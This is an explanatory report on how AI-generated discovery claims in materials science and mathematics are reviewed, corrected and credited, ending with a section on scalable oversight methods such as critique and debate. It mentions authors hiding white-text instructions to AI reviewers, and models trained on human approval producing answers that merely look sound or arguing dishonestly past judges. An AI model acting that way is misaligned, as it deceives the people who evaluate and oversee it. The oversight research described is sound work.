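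Solving a hard problem used to be good evidence of understanding because nobody could do it without developing new ideas. The solver then passed those ideas on, partly in ways that no checker measures. A contributor to the Lean community's discussion archive notes that human authors convey insight through how they order an argument and choose notation. A machine-generated proof can pass every test without conveying that kind of insight.

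Formalising a proof doesn't necessarily help other mathematicians use it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis contrasts Mathlib, whose human editors organise its definitions so that others can build on them, with a 200,000-line machine-written proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres. Lean accepts both, but mathematicians have no intelligible way to reuse parts of the long proof. Bessis also describes a theorem from his own research that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist, a contribution that a checker can't measure because it only confirms finished statements.

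DeMillo and Lipton go further and call the October release "industrial pollution". In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. They now fear that hundreds of unread manuscripts will exhaust the attention this process needs. This is a serious worry for the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof, because only human readers can establish whether they are right. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the other 300. Once someone has confirmed that the statement proved in Lean matches the manuscript's claim, the result is true whether or not anyone has understood the argument.

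In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not for keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide what should happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen, as if they were spectators. They can decide, for example, which of the 372 groups deserve the effort of understanding. This is a triage problem like the one for crystals, except that a proof's value depends on how many other questions its method might answer.

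Volunteers rewriting OpenAI's manuscripts can freely reorganise any that have both a formal proof and a confirmed statement, since the theorem will stay true even if the new explanation contains a mistake. When a manuscript has neither, the rewriter may be the first person to read every line and should expect to find errors.

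## Journal review and correction of AI discovery claims

For a paper in a scientific journal, the first careful readers outside the project are usually two to four referees, specialists who advise the editor on whether to publish. When a paper reports hundreds of thousands of candidates, referees can examine the method and some examples, but they can't check the whole list. Spending only ten seconds on each of GNoME's 381,000 crystals would take

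381,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 1,060 hours

or about six months of full-time work for one person.

### What MatterGen's referees checked

The GNoME paper lists no referee reports among its supplementary files, but *Nature* published the reports on MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal generator, in a *Peer Review File*. The two papers make similar kinds of claims, so the MatterGen reports help show what referees can do.

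Three referees read the first version of the MatterGen paper. One, apparently a machine-learning specialist, checked the equations, asked whether one was missing a minus sign, and had no concerns about the data. Another, who knew magnetic compounds well, worried that MatterGen produced too many crystals with very little symmetry, and noticed that every structure file in the supplement had the lowest possible symmetry. Software often writes files that way by default, but missing symmetry also led Cheetham and Seshadri to suspect false ordering throughout GNoME's list.

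The third referee concentrated on definitions and objected that the number of stable structures dropped sharply under a stricter cutoff. The referee also cited Leeman and colleagues' critique of the A-Lab to argue that a material isn't new just because it is missing from a database, and pointed out that nobody had made any of the predicted materials.

MatterGen's developers responded with new measures of novelty, more comparisons with rival systems and, it seems, the synthesis of TaCr₂O₆. That satisfied all three referees. A fourth, who joined for the second round, questioned the new compound's formula. Its six oxygen atoms carry a total charge of −12. If each chromium atom has its usual charge of +3, the tantalum atom must supply the rest:

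12 − (2 × 3) = +6

Tantalum's charge normally goes no higher than +5. In TaCrO₄, an oxide with equal parts tantalum and chromium, the usual charges balance exactly (5 + 3 = 8). Juelsholt later identified this 1971 compound as a close relative of MatterGen's "new" material. The referee's question therefore pointed towards the problem, but the paper was still published with its claim of novelty.

Referees also take much on trust. The developers supplied no code with the first version. In the second round, one referee had not tested the code but was satisfied by a promise to release it. Another found the code "well-commented and understandable" but had not installed it.

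The methods section of *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the GNoME paper, reports 4,235 matches between GNoME's compositions and the main database of measured crystals, with formulas rounded to whole numbers. The developers' software could read 4,180 of the measured structures, and 736 of these (18%) matched GNoME's arrangement of atoms. The other 3,444 are not necessarily failed predictions. One composition can form several crystals, rounding can make a disordered compound look ordered, and the developers consider their matching rule conservative. But a chemist refereeing the paper could have checked 60 of them at random, without any code, and sorted the wrong structures from the harmless mismatches. That would have been more informative than the 736 successes alone.

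### How the A-Lab paper was corrected

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | *Nature* publishes the A-Lab paper |
| Within days | Robert Palgrave criticises it on social media |
| December 2023 | Gerbrand Ceder replies with additional data |
| March 2024 | Leeman and colleagues publish their re-analysis in another journal |
| 19 January 2026 | *Nature* publishes the correction |

The correction appeared almost 26 months after the paper and 22 months after the detailed critique. The A-Lab team needed some of that time to refine its X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers needed some to assess the results. Neither step obviously needs 22 months, and *Nature* has not explained how the time was divided.

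*Nature*'s correction procedure was better than its speed. The journal did more than print the team's reply to its critics. Reviewers assessed the re-analysed data after publication, and the journal replaced the article's text, main results figure and supplementary data, as Szymanski and colleagues describe in the notice. An annotated copy marks each change in wording, so readers can see which claims the team gave up.

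Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, compares an overstated claim to a debt that scientists can settle by adding evidence or weakening the claim. The A-Lab team did both. It used the new refinements to defend 36 compounds and withdrew the claim that they were new to science. Li cites a report in *Chemical & Engineering News*, a trade magazine, that some questions remain unanswered.

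The critique reached specialists much faster than the correction did. The third referee was using it to review MatterGen, another *Nature* paper, which came out a year before the A-Lab correction. Readers who did not know about the critique would have taken the original text at face value. A correction also does not change the papers that cited the old version. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review article, gives the A-Lab's result as 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, while *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the corrected 36 from 57.

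### Corrections, retractions, comments and silence

*Nature* does not appear to have amended the GNoME paper in the three years since it came out, but this does not show whether the critics are right. The A-Lab dispute was about what particular powders contained, which reviewers could assess from the X-ray data. Most objections to GNoME are about what "material" and "discovery" should mean, or whether DFT's perfectly ordered crystals resemble real ones. The paper defines "stable" by calculation, and a journal is unlikely to correct a number that is accurate under the paper's own definition.

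In August 2024, however, Google DeepMind expanded the public dataset from 381,000 entries to more than 520,000 by including all crystals within 0.001 electronvolts per atom of the hull. The page that hosts the data includes an explanation of the new rule and a warning that the data is for "theoretical modeling only" and should be used with caution. Someone who downloads the dataset to check the paper will therefore find about 139,000 extra crystals, described more cautiously than the paper's title suggests.

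| Response | Example | What a later reader can conclude | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The A-Lab paper | The journal accepts the claims as amended | How far it agrees with the critics on everything else |
| Retraction or withdrawal | Three of OpenAI's October manuscripts | Nobody should rely on the main result | Whether any part is still usable |
| Published comment | Leeman and colleagues on the A-Lab | Named experts dispute the result, for reasons anyone can examine | Whether the authors or the journal accept those reasons |
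| No action | The GNoME paper | Very little | Whether anyone asked for a change, and why none followed |

A comment can be more useful than a correction to a reader with some expertise, because it sets out the argument. But it often appears in a different journal, where readers of the original may never see it. A retraction is the clearest signal, but it applies to the whole paper. Retracting the A-Lab paper would have discarded the evidence that an automated laboratory can find working recipes, along with the claims that failed.

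### The Toner-Rodgers preprint

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint (a paper that has not yet been reviewed) on how AI affects discovery. The paper did not list any candidate materials. According to The Decoder, it described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers, where using an AI tool supposedly raised a team's output of new materials by 44%, its patent filings by 39% and its product innovations by 17%.

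People arguing about AI and science wanted numbers like these, and the figures spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress all cited the preprint. Two leading MIT economists praised it.

On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the preprint by Toner-Rodgers, who had by then left the university. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in one of its footnotes, said they had taken their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February. They advised people not to rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

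Peer review had not caught the problem because the preprint had not gone through it. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but no refereed journal had published it. Readers seem to have treated the praise and the press coverage as a substitute for peer review.

Referees might well have missed the paper's problems, because they generally judge whether the conclusions follow from the data and assume that the data exists. An economics journal would also tend to choose economists, who could assess the statistics but might not notice implausible claims about materials research. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the first doubts came from a scientist and programmer with a degree in materials science, who asked MIT professors how the AI tool worked and how it had increased innovation. MIT has not disclosed what was wrong, citing student privacy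 laws, so outsiders cannot say which routine check would have found it.

MIT understood that only authors could ask the preprint server arXiv to withdraw a paper, so it told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw his. When he had not, it asked arXiv directly to mark the paper as withdrawn. Publications that had relied on the results had to correct their own coverage. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), published about two weeks before MIT's announcement, now opens with an editor's note quoting the university. The episode took six months, far less than the A-Lab correction, but it depended on a university with authority over the author, and a company's preprint has no equivalent institution behind it.

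### More papers to review, and AI tools to review them

Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argues in the July 2026 editorial *AI in scientific publishing* that AI is making publishing slower and more expensive. He says publishers need more human effort than before to check AI-generated papers rigorously and protect the scientific record.

Even a modest rise in submissions creates a lot of work. Suppose a journal sends 1,000 papers a year to three referees each, and one in four people it invites agrees to review. It needs 3,000 reports and has to send 12,000 invitations. A 20% rise in submissions adds 600 reports and 2,400 invitations, and the extra authors may be too busy with their own AI-assisted papers to accept. Each paper also takes more work to review when it contains thousands of candidates.

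In *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp expects little relief from technology. Thorp lists eight earlier innovations that were supposed to save money or eliminate jobs, from CD-ROMs for chemistry classes to electronic health records, and reports that none has done so. This is a fair warning about budgets, but a weaker argument against using the tools. One of the eight, putting journals online, made papers much easier to find, whether or not it saved money.

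Thorp's own journals provide part of the answer to him. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) describes how *Science* has worked with a company called DataSeer to check whether its papers follow the rule that authors must share their data and code. Software suits this job because the question is narrow and an editor can easily confirm the answer. AI can also find errors in the science itself, as OSVERIFY did in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it.

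Letting an AI system write the whole review is riskier. SciELO's *The Future of the Scientific Article in the Age of AI* cites an editorial complaint in the chemistry journal *ACS Nano* that AI-generated reviews are becoming alike and create "false efficiencies" that overwhelm human editors. An AI system can produce a review in seconds, but an editor still needs time to read it, and more time if some of its objections are wrong. Publishers already use AI for integrity checks, but Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery* describes them as still highly vulnerable to poor AI-generated papers.

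Authors can also learn what an AI reviewer misses. The best system in Litvak's test missed 29 planted errors. An author with no intent to deceive could run it before submitting, fix everything it found, and still submit a paper with those 29 errors, which the journal would probably miss too if it used the same system. The errors that every system missed were all deletions, so leaving out an inconvenient detail is apparently less likely to be caught than misstating it. A dishonest author could also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in white text on a white page. Journals can make a tool's weaknesses harder to exploit by keeping their choice of tool private and changing it often, though honest authors then lose a useful check.

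### Rules that journals could adopt

The easiest change would be to require every bulk claim to come with what Li calls an explicit non-claim. GNoME's could have been "We have not made any of these crystals." That sentence would have prevented much of the argument over "discovered". However, press offices would not have to repeat it, and the A-Lab's critics would still have had to show that its claims about the powders were wrong.

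A random audit before publication would provide stronger evidence. Two experts who each judged 60 entries from a list like GNoME's, at ten minutes an entry, would need 20 hours in total. If 80% of the entries had doubtful ordering, which is roughly what the disorder models later predicted, the audit would measure that share to within about 10 percentage points, precise enough to justify changing a paper's title. However, somebody has to decide what counts as an error, and developers who ran their own audit could choose the most lenient definition. An editor could prevent this by agreeing the definition with the referees before anyone draws the sample, but would still need to find experts with 20 hours to spare. If checking an entry requires synthesizing the material, the audit could delay a paper by months. When a paper's main result is a count and experts can judge the entries by reading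 them, the audit seems worth the delay.

Depositing all the raw data would have helped both later re-analyses of laboratory results. Leeman and colleagues had to trace the A-Lab's X-ray patterns from published plots, and Juelsholt had to guess a correction for MatterGen's instrument. With the original files, their conclusions would have been harder to dispute, and the A-Lab correction might have come sooner. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* also recommends counting attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed products separately, which requires records of the failures.

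Some of this data is unwieldy. GNoME's billions of proposed structures take up terabytes even in a compact form. Companies may also refuse to release data, or promise it and take a long time to deliver. In June 2025, 18 months after the announcement, the GNoME data page still listed the search paths and the code for training the models as "upcoming". Depositing data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at it, as MatterGen's referees showed with the code. Authors can deposit invented data too, though the files at least give a suspicious reader something to examine.

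A public version history would let readers see which claims have changed and when. The A-Lab's annotated copy does this well for one correction. A history would be more useful for large lists than for ordinary papers, because developers keep adding and removing entries. But readers would have to open the history to learn of a change, and having one could make it easier to release a careless first version and correct it after the press coverage. A journal could limit this practice by requiring a dated notice at the top of the paper whenever a headline number or a key definition, such as the meaning of "novel", changes.

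None of these measures works without referees from the right field. MatterGen's machine-learning referee could find a missing minus sign but was poorly placed to recognise an oxide from 1971. The referee who asked about tantalum's charge came much closer to recognising it. For a list of inorganic crystals, at least one referee should be a chemist who makes such compounds, and a paper that identifies them from powder patterns also needs an expert in X-ray refinement. Few people have these skills, and many of them collaborate or compete with the authors, so requiring such a referee for every paper of this kind could leave submissions waiting for months. Editors could ask a specialist for a short report on a single question, which takes less time than a full review. For both the A-Lab and MatterGen, the most important question was whether the product might be a known disordered compound.

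## Who does the checking and what they gain from it

Specialists usually write short reports for journals without pay, and much of the checking that follows a large release of candidates is also unpaid. The company pays to generate the candidates and gets the publicity, while people outside it assess them on their own time.

### Who bears the cost

Academic specialists do the most visible checking. Leeman and colleagues, seven chemists at Princeton and University College London, reviewed the A-Lab's 43 products and mainly contributed knowledge that takes years to acquire. They recognised five as relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used, and knew of papers from the 1980s that described disordered versions. They declined to refine all 43 patterns again because they considered it the A-Lab team's responsibility to prove its syntheses.

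In mathematics, some of the checkers were people whose ideas the model had used. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised an argument in one of OpenAI's August proofs, about packing balls in high-dimensional space. Miller and a collaborator had published the argument in 2016, so the most Miller could gain was a citation for work he had already done. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some colleagues found that another result relied on ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI amended its announcement and said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

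Doctoral students often have less choice about whether to do the checking. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of graduate students and postdocs. One respondent describes receiving AI-generated proofs to check from several professors and feeling demoted from collaborator to "machine checker". Another needed to understand an AI-generated paper before continuing a project. The main theorem was unreadable, none of the paper's human authors could explain it, and the project stalled for several weeks.

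Database curators have to deal with whatever nobody else has checked. When Prein and colleagues found that the Materials Project had labelled three known compounds as theoretical, somebody had to correct the entries. Google DeepMind recommends that funders pay properly for looking after data, but mainly so that AI agents can use the data.

### What each side receives

The GNoME and A-Lab papers appeared in *Nature*. The critiques appeared in *Chemistry of Materials* and *PRX Energy*, respectable specialist journals with far fewer readers. The original papers also seem to have been cited far more, though the available counts are a poor measure of the difference.

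| Paper | Count |
|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues on the A-Lab | 270, apparently citations |
| Cheetham and Seshadri on GNoME | 33, apparently citations |
| Leeman and colleagues on the A-Lab (preprint) | 3 citations, 4,617 downloads |

None of these counts is dated. The first two come from the same index, SciSpace, but concern different disputes. The third covers only the preprint of the critique, not the version in *PRX Energy*. A fair comparison would use counts for the GNoME paper, the A-Lab paper and both critiques from one index on the same day. It would also separate approving citations from critical ones, since a disputed paper receives both. The downloads are more informative because they suggest that thousands of people wanted to read the critique, but a hiring committee is more likely to look at citations.

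Better evidence comes from the social sciences. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared papers from psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and only about 12% of citations made after a failed replication acknowledged it. Materials chemists may acknowledge failed checks more often, but one review article still gives the A-Lab's result as 41 novel compounds.

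The US Department of Energy's basic energy sciences programme sponsored Cheetham and Seshadri's critique of GNoME. A catalogue record lists the same programme among the funders of the A-Lab paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. A basic research grant can therefore support a critique if its holders are willing to spend time on one, but this doesn't show that a proposal to check GNoME would have won a grant.

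### Why too few people check

Economists would call a published check a public good: everyone can use it, including those who paid nothing towards it. Suppose that a check takes *c* days and saves each of *n* research groups *b* days of wasted work. The field gains if

*nb* > *c*

but the group that does the work gains only if

*b* + *r* > *c*

where *r* is the value of the credit it receives, measured in days. If a check takes 20 days and would save 200 groups one day each, the field spends 20 days to save 200. The group that does it saves one day and loses 20, so it has no reason to start unless the credit is worth at least 19 days. Each group does better by waiting for another to go first.

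The credit also depends on the answer. A journal may well publish the news that a famous result is wrong, but few editors want a paper reporting that 385 crystals were as described. Suppose that a check has a 60% chance of becoming a paper if it finds a serious fault and a 5% chance if it doesn't. For a claim that is 80% likely to be faulty, the overall chance of a paper is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49%

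When a check is publishable only if it finds a fault, checking a claim that is 10% likely to be faulty has about a 10% chance of leading to a publication. A chemist who needs publications will therefore check the claims that already look wrong. Published checks then make AI-generated candidates look worse than they are, while a sound set of candidates may never get the confirmation that would make it useful. Leeman and colleagues published their confirmation of CaFe₂P₂O₉ in a paper about the faults in the other 42 products.

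Organised replication has usually needed special funding, and even then it is slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, funded by a private foundation, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. It took eight years and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because the papers left out so much detail that the team had to ask the original researchers for it, and some did not help. Missing detail is less of a problem when checking a large set of computed candidates, provided the developers release the files.

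### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Junior researchers are the least able to take on unrewarded work, and many of those in mathematics now doubt that they will stay. Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT surveyed graduate students and postdocs through an online form from 17 September to 8 October 2026. They asked colleagues at other universities to forward the form, and it also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, about 85% from graduate students and the rest from postdocs. Most respondents were in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

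Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all of them replied before OpenAI released its hundreds of proofs on 6 October.

The figure describes the people who answered and can't safely be generalized to all early-career mathematicians. Nobody knows how many people saw the form, so there is no response rate, and those most worried about AI were probably the most likely to fill it in. The sample wasn't random, so a margin of error would be misleading. Respondents were asked only for the direction of the change, so a fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. They weren't asked for a cause either, although the survey was plainly about AI. Brandenberger and colleagues say the survey is not rigorous data collection and call it an "informal temperature check".

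One survey question was whether respondents would still want a career in mathematics if their main creative task became "proof digestion", meaning everything between the formal validation of a proof and the community's understanding of it. In the written answers, one respondent could not imagine anyone funding such work on a large scale, and thought the idea came mostly from people who already had tenure. Another was more hopeful, and expected universities to value teaching and exposition more once new theorems become easy to produce. Strain on reviewing was among the most widely shared worries, whatever respondents thought of AI in general.

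They also pay for some of the tools. Of the 181 who answered a question about AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly themselves, and 12% had free access from an AI company. If many of these people leave mathematics, fewer specialists will be able to check proofs in ten years.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had set out a collective position on credit before the October release, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June. The declaration grew out of a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls it "an excellent starting point".

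The declaration warns that AI models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. It makes human authors solely responsible for ensuring that AI-assisted results are correct and citations are complete. Authors who can't properly trace an idea should say so in the paper. Under this rule, whoever published the August proof would have been responsible for finding Miller's 2016 argument.

The declaration warns that using AI may come to be rewarded "for its own sake". Universities and funders might then favour both problems that suit the machines and people who have access to them. The declaration also objects to companies announcing results by press release before other mathematicians can evaluate them. It predicts that students and early-career researchers will suffer most from many of these changes.

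To help referees, the declaration asks authors to disclose their tools, give precise references and supply formal proofs where feasible. It also suggests that mathematical organisations might require outside review before submission. These measures would reduce the work each check takes, but the declaration doesn't propose paying referees or giving them credit, so the incentive problem would remain.

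The rule on human authorship has prominent critics, whose objections Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, describes in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* Timothy Gowers imagines an AI system that finds problems by itself, solves them and formalises the solutions, leaving nothing for a human to take credit or responsibility for. Thomas Hales objects on the same grounds. Harris replies that authorship is a social convention, which mathematicians will have to settle politically. Gowers's case is persuasive for a proof that Lean has checked, but somebody still has to confirm the formal statement and find the earlier work. Naming a responsible person or company matters much more when there is no formal proof, because otherwise the first reader has to do all the checking.

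More than 3,300 people had endorsed the declaration by about the end of July, according to Harris, but none listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation. The declaration therefore has most influence over people who already do the checking. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) proposes that mathematicians put pressure on the companies by making enforceable standards of verification and attribution a condition of working with them.

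### Money for validation

Governments and companies have begun to pay for laboratory tests of AI-generated ideas. *Conjecture Machines*, a Google DeepMind policy paper, describes three main sources of this funding.

The US government's Genesis Mission will connect the experimental facilities of the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and the AI industry. The National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of facilities, which Google DeepMind describes as an investment in automated laboratories. Google DeepMind gives independent scientists access to Co-Scientist, its agent for generating hypotheses, and funding for laboratory experiments to test the hypotheses that agents help produce.

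All three fund verification in the sense of testing whether a new idea works, but none, as described, reserves money for checking a claim that somebody else has already announced. A chemist might be able to use one of the new facilities to repeat an A-Lab synthesis, but would compete for time with people who hope to discover something. Google DeepMind's funding is the closest to an independent test because outside scientists do the experiments, but the company also built the agent, and the scientists have their own hopes for the hypothesis. The results would be much more informative if every recipient had to publish failures as well as successes.

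Some checks would cost very little by comparison. The audit design described earlier, with two experts judging 385 crystals for ten minutes each, takes about 128 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is

128 × $100 = $12,800

or about one part in 8,000 of the National Science Foundation's $100 million. Proofs are more expensive. Reading 79 of OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts at a hundred hours each would cost $790,000 at the same rate, which is a lot for a mathematics department and very little for a leading AI company.

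### Ways to pay and credit checkers

The most direct remedy is to make whoever generates the candidates pay for an audit. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that authors who report AI-produced mathematics have done substantially less work than other mathematicians and should face a higher burden of proof. One of the survey's respondents suggested that AI companies hire people to edit their proofs, since this would create jobs and ensure that somebody had read them. Having to pay for checks would also give companies a reason to release fewer and better candidates. Paying would be harder for a small university group, which can now generate a large set of candidates almost as easily as a company can, so the charge might have to depend on the developer's budget.

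A paid auditor may report what the client wants in order to be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those firms often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and remeasured some of the emissions. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

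A similar pool could work for scientific claims. Companies would pay into it, a learned society would choose the experts and agree the definition of an error, and the experts would publish whatever they found. Auditors could still depend on a company in other ways. In a small field, they may hope for a job there, use its models for free or collaborate with its staff. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence avoided the problem of fees by working unpaid, but unpaid work suits professors with secure salaries better than postdocs looking for their next post.

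Giving checkers credit is cheaper than paying them. Making them co-authors of the original paper would add a line to their CVs, but it would also give them a stake in the paper's success. A separate audit report, with named authors and a permanent identifier that others can cite, gives them credit without that stake and can record that a set of claims was sound. The report helps a junior researcher only if hiring committees count it. Several of the survey's respondents expected committees to keep counting papers, which AI now makes easier to produce.

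Bounties reward people for finding errors. The ERROR programme, which researchers at the University of Bern helped launch in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine an influential paper, plus a bonus that is larger for more serious errors. The basic fee matters because reviewers receive it even if they find nothing wrong. The original authors must agree to take part, which protects them from being investigated without warning but probably excludes the papers that most need checking.

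Bounties for errors in large datasets would need a different payment scheme. If 80% of GNoME's 381,000 crystals have doubtful ordering, a bounty of $100 per faulty entry would cost about $30 million for a single discovery. It would make more sense to pay once for each kind of fault, based on how many entries it affects, and to require the person reporting it to supply a rule that a computer can use to find those entries. Bounties also attract hasty or machine-written reports that somebody has to check, so a small refundable deposit for each report might be necessary.

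Dedicated posts suit work that is slow or unlikely to produce a surprising result worth publishing. One person working 2,000 hours a year could supply the labour for about 15 audits like the one estimated above, though no single chemist would have the expertise for all of them. A permanent salary also makes it easier to report an unwelcome result. The Leiden Declaration asks funders to support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are financially independent of industry, and such posts would fit well there. However, university budgets may be shifting from staff to AI. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between spending 2,000 dollars on AI use for a professor and 40,000 dollars a year on a postdoc, and had no faith that the administrator would choose the postdoc.

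## Supervising AI systems whose work exceeds what experts can check

Paying more people to check AI output helps only if someone can judge it. Companies that build AI systems have an extra reason to worry about this, because they also train their models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more common. When people can't tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, training rewards both. Their approval is then poor evidence that the model deserves trust, because the model has been trained to produce answers people approve of, whether or not those answers are sound.

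Supervising AI systems whose work exceeds what experts can check is part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably on their own.

### The main methods

The simplest method is to have a model list possible errors in an output and have a person check each one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs, where confirming a bug that a model points out is much easier than finding it. OSVERIFY also relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people with model-written critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. But model critics also invent problems, and larger models write answers that are harder to criticise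 even as they become better critics, according to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the critic has an opponent.

1. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers to a question.
2. Over several turns, each attacks the weakest points in the other's case.
3. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
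4. If the developer is using debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

Suppose two models had debated whether MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide was new. One could have cited the 1971 oxide and explained that a quarter turn makes the structures match. The judge could then have looked up the old paper, even if they would never have found it on their own.

In the computer science theory behind debate, if both sides argue as well as possible, a judge who can only do quick calculations can in principle reach the right answer to problems far too long to work through, because each exchange narrows the dispute until only one small step is left to check. In practice, a dishonest debater may build a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also questions the theory's assumption that AI's advantage lies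 in computing power. The advantage may lie more in knowing facts that people haven't learned, which fits the oxide case, where the missing information was in an old paper.

A third approach breaks a task into parts that people can check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two versions, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants and combining their answers. A new model learns to imitate the person and assistants working together, and copies of it become the assistants for harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, people train models to help with evaluation, then use that help to judge harder work.

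A related method, process supervision, rates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used both kinds of rating to pick the best of many solutions to competition mathematics problems. Rating the steps led to the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for rating the outcome. Open-ended work by AI agents often has no agreed label for each step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to tell whether process supervision, debate or recursive reward modelling works best for such work.

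Breaking a task into parts also fails if any part is left out. For example, the checks on MatterGen's final candidates missed the known disordered compound.

To test these methods, researchers need questions with known answers. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts use the method under test to supervise a model that knows more than they do. They get no help from experts, who grade the result afterwards. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues had people answer exam questions and questions about long texts while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These people did better than either the assistant or people working alone. Like the CASP contest for protein structures, sandwiching works only where someone already has the answer.

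### What debate experiments have found

The early results of debate looked very good. Irving and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, then let two debaters choose which pixels to reveal. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and stories that only the debaters could read. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and hid the story in the same way.

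| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | A program that saw six pixels | 59.4% (random pixels) | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People who couldn't read the story | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People who couldn't read the story | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker models that couldn't read the story | 48% (no help) | 76% |

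In all of these, the debaters could show the judge evidence that the judge lacked. Quoting the right sentence from a hidden story helps such a judge a great deal, but an expert reading a flawed proof already has the whole text. In 2024, when Google DeepMind researchers let judges see everything the debaters saw, debate no longer consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues may have found part of the reason. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, and the judges could see both the problem and the answer. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument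 added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

The best recent evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People without relevant expertise chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but barely changed with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

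Debate clearly beat the single adviser, but its 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing between two statements. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give an interval of about 47% to 68% for that accuracy. Taking a weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in groups of similar AI judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as an individual judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but apparently lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

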